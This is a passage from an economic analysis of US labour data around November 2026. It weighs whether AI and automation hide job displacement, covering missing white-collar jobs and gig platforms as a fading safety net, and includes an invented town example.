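Economists still disagree about what the November 2026 figures mean. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute argues in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons, because workers left the labour force. The labour force did shrink by 178,000 over the month. But the number of people outside it who wanted a job also fell, by 547,000, and the number who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them fell by 120,000. We would expect both numbers to rise if people were leaving because they had given up on finding work. However, monthly changes of this size can easily be noise.

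The apparent loss of a million people from the labour force over the past year is probably a statistical artefact. Berger explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January but doesn't revise the earlier months, so comparing November 2025 with November 2026 mixes two sets of estimates. An experimental series from the bureau, which also applies the new estimates to earlier months, shows the labour force growing by 337,000. Since unemployment fell by about 900,000, employment must have risen by more than a million, whereas the published totals show it falling by 123,000. Berger warns that new population estimates due within weeks could change this picture.

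Involuntary part-time work has improved too, falling by 8 percent in November and by 19 percent over the year, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, said that employers seemed to be giving more hours to existing staff, which is faster and cheaper than hiring. That helps part-timers who want more hours, but for a while it does little for people looking for a job. The fall in unemployment over the year was almost entirely among people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less.

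### Hidden displacement, slow growth or enough regular jobs

Yang argues that machines have displaced many workers and that the headline unemployment rate leaves them out. The best case for this doesn't need the 94 percent figure. Displaced workers can stop looking for a job, take a few hours of gig work or accept a worse job, and none of them will then count as unemployed. Robots do seem to have driven people out of the workforce in parts of the United States before 2007, and the low employment rate of 2015 showed that many people can be out of work without appearing in the unemployment statistics.

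But people who drop out lower the employment rate, and people who can't get enough gigs should raise involuntary part-time work. Neither measure now shows a problem on that scale. If displaced workers were becoming freelancers, self-employment should be growing. It is falling, perhaps at an increasing rate, according to Dean Baker's *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* (2026). Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, suggests that health care may be a factor. Self-employed people usually have to buy their own insurance, so a job that includes it becomes more attractive when insurance is expensive. The fall in self-employment is weak evidence about drivers who mistakenly describe themselves as employees, but it is hard to reconcile with a large hidden movement of office workers into freelancing.

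The economic historian Aaron Benanav agrees with Yang that there is too little good work, but he attributes this mainly to slow economic growth rather than to machines. *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) argues that the world has had more manufacturing capacity than it can use since the 1970s, so output has grown slowly and no other sector has replaced manufacturing as a source of fast growth. Suppose output per factory worker rises by 3 percent a year. If factories sell 4 percent more each year, they need about 1 percent more workers. If sales grow by only 1 percent, they need about 2 percent fewer, even though productivity is rising as fast as before, and people will blame the robots because slower sales growth is harder to see.

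Benanav also explains why low demand for labour may not lead to mass unemployment. Most people can't afford to be out of work for long, so they take part-time or insecure service jobs and end up underemployed instead. This fits the United States of 2015 well. His strongest evidence against the automation theory is that productivity growth slowed in the years when machines were supposedly replacing workers on a large scale, which should have sped it up.

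The American figures since then fit Benanav's argument less well. Job growth is slow, averaging 47,000 a month over the three months to November, but involuntary part-time work has been falling, when weak demand for workers should have made it rise. Baker and Berger attribute much of the slow growth to a shortage of new workers, with net immigration near zero. Baker estimates that the normal pace is now only about 30,000 to 60,000 jobs a month. But Benanav's argument is about the whole world economy, and it may still hold in countries where most people work informally. Generative AI might also raise productivity fast enough to weaken his case against the automation theory.

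A more optimistic group of economists emphasises that about nine in ten American workers still have regular jobs, much as in 1995, despite the spread of robots and the internet since then. Katz and Krueger came close to this position after revising their own estimate. As a description of how people work, this view is the best supported of these, and the tax records are broadly consistent with it.

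The share of workers in regular jobs doesn't show whether there are enough jobs. Most workers also had regular jobs in late 2009, when 10% of the labour force was unemployed. A regular job doesn't guarantee good pay either, as the outsourced cleaners in Goldschmidt and Schmieder's study show. And the latest count of work arrangements is from July 2023, before AI agents could do much office work.

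Carl Weinberg's claim that the economy is at or very near full employment needs separate evidence. In November, about 6.9 million people were unemployed, another 5.5 million were outside the labour force but wanted a job, and 4.5 million part-time workers wanted full-time work. That is nearly 17 million people, although some of them couldn't have started work immediately and some would have been between jobs even in a strong economy. Wage growth also casts doubt on the claim. Employers should have to raise pay when workers are scarce, but Rainey reports that hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Baker sees some evidence that pay growth is now speeding up, especially for low-wage workers. If it overtakes inflation and stays above it, Weinberg will have a much better case.

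### The missing white-collar jobs

Office work is the best current candidate for hidden displacement. Irwin and Brown describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

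If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs corresponded to an unemployed person, the unemployment rate would be about 4.9 percent instead of 4.0. So the people expected to fill those jobs can't all be unemployed, unless the trend was a poor guide to how many office jobs there would have been. Some may never have joined the workforce, because the trend comes from years with more immigration. Others may have taken jobs outside offices, where hiring continued.

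Suppose a graduate applies for junior analyst jobs for a year and then becomes the full-time manager of a coffee shop. She is employed in a regular job with enough hours, so she doesn't show up in any measure in the table. The Ludwig Institute's rate won't include her either if she earns enough. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks a version of this problem, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually need a degree. It was a little over 40 percent in 2025, but it has often been around that level since the 1990s, so AI can't be the main reason it is high.

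The employment rate at ages 25 to 54 is also a poor guide to junior hiring, because many of the people affected are under 25. Among graduates aged 25 and over, the unemployment rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent in the year to November. We would expect this if employers are keeping experienced staff and hiring few beginners, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the job market for graduates is improving.

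Job advertisements give the second story some support. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings jumped in October in fields vulnerable to AI, led by finance and professional services. Openings across the economy rose to 4.6 percent of all jobs, from a low of 4.0 percent in December 2025. But the hiring rate held steady, and advertising a job costs a company very little. If hiring in these fields doesn't pick up over the next few months, the extra openings will be weak evidence for the second story.

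Few of the missing office workers seem to have moved into contract work, since self-employment is falling and Upwork is shrinking. Some may be freelancing alongside another job.

### When the safety net is automated too

Contract work could still hide future job losses if there is enough of it. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, doubts there will be. In a column that also appeared in The Straits Times as *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (2026), she argues that platform work has become a safety net for people who lose regular jobs or can't get one, and that automation is now removing that safety net. Uber calls platform work a "flexible safety net" for some drivers in its warning about robotaxis, according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

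There is good evidence that people use platforms as a safety net. Emilie Jackson's tax data show that gig work cushioned the incomes of people who had lost their jobs, at least at first. O'Connor cites a 2023 World Bank report that describes online gig work as a substitute for unemployment insurance. The report estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers worldwide, a range too wide to be much help in measuring the size of this safety net.

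China is her clearest example. Construction there has been in a long slump and factories have been automating. Meanwhile, the number of people delivering food or driving for platforms rose by 10 million in two years, to 53 million by 2025, according to a Chinese research centre she cites. If all 10 million, about 2 percent of the urban workforce, had been unemployed instead, the urban unemployment rate would have been noticeably higher than around 5 percent. But not all of them had lost jobs, and some probably have other work. O'Connor reports that the head of one of China's largest online retailers expects robots to replace his 700,000 delivery workers eventually.

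Platforms can hide both the initial job loss and later losses of work, because a displaced worker can start without being hired and run out of work without being dismissed. O'Connor expects the damage to appear as fewer tasks and lower income, which official statistics measure poorly.

In a hypothetical town, 30 of the 1,000 people in the labour force make their living through platforms. Office software eliminates 20 regular jobs. Later, driverless cars and AI take over half of the platform work.

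| Stage | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Part-timers who want full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 960 | 40 | 4.0% | 25 |
| 20 office workers lose their jobs; 15 turn to platforms and 5 look for jobs | 955 | 45 | 4.5% | 25 |
| Platform work halves, and all 45 platform workers get half their usual hours | 955 | 45 | 4.5% | 70 |
| 25 platform workers give up; 15 look for jobs and 10 stop looking | 930 | 60 | 6.1% | 25 |

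*An invented example. It assumes that all the platform workers want full-time hours.*

Without platforms, the unemployment rate would rise to 6 percent as soon as the office workers lost their jobs. With them, it stays at 4.5 percent until people give up on platform work, then rises even though no employer has dismissed anyone that month. Involuntary part-time work rises first but has fallen again by the time unemployment rises, because fewer platform workers are sharing the remaining work. Someone who looked only at the unemployment rate would probably not trace its rise to the office layoffs.

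Real platform workers may not report their shorter hours this accurately. A driver who waits twice as long between fares may tell an interviewer that he still worked 40 hours, so his reported hours stay the same and only his income falls. Claims for unemployment benefits won't show the problem either, because American contractors generally can't claim them. Marketplace reported that first-time claims were at historic lows in early December.

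More workers may also need temporary work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it projects that about 11 million workers, with a range of 6 to 16 million, will need a new occupation, and that only one in seven of them could move into a growing one with little or no retraining. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require some credential or certificate. An office clerk training for two years to become a nurse needs an income in the meantime. Driving for an app is an obvious choice, though the same forecast lists transport among the declining occupations.

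New platforms are appearing in health care and AI training, but as O'Connor points out, they won't necessarily take on the same people. The better reply to her, at least for the United States, is that most people who were unemployed in 2004 and working again in 2005 had regular jobs. If unemployed people continue to find mostly regular jobs, losing platform work will cost many people useful side income without causing much unemployment.

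How much unemployment the loss of platform work could cause depends on how many people live on that work, and estimates vary widely. In 2023, about 530,000 platform workers had at least $15,000 in profit from self-employment. If all of them lost that work and looked for a job without finding one, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0 to about 4.3 percent. But in one survey, 1.6 percent of adults did platform work as their main job. That implies more than 4 million people, and the same calculation would put the unemployment rate at about 6.5 percent.
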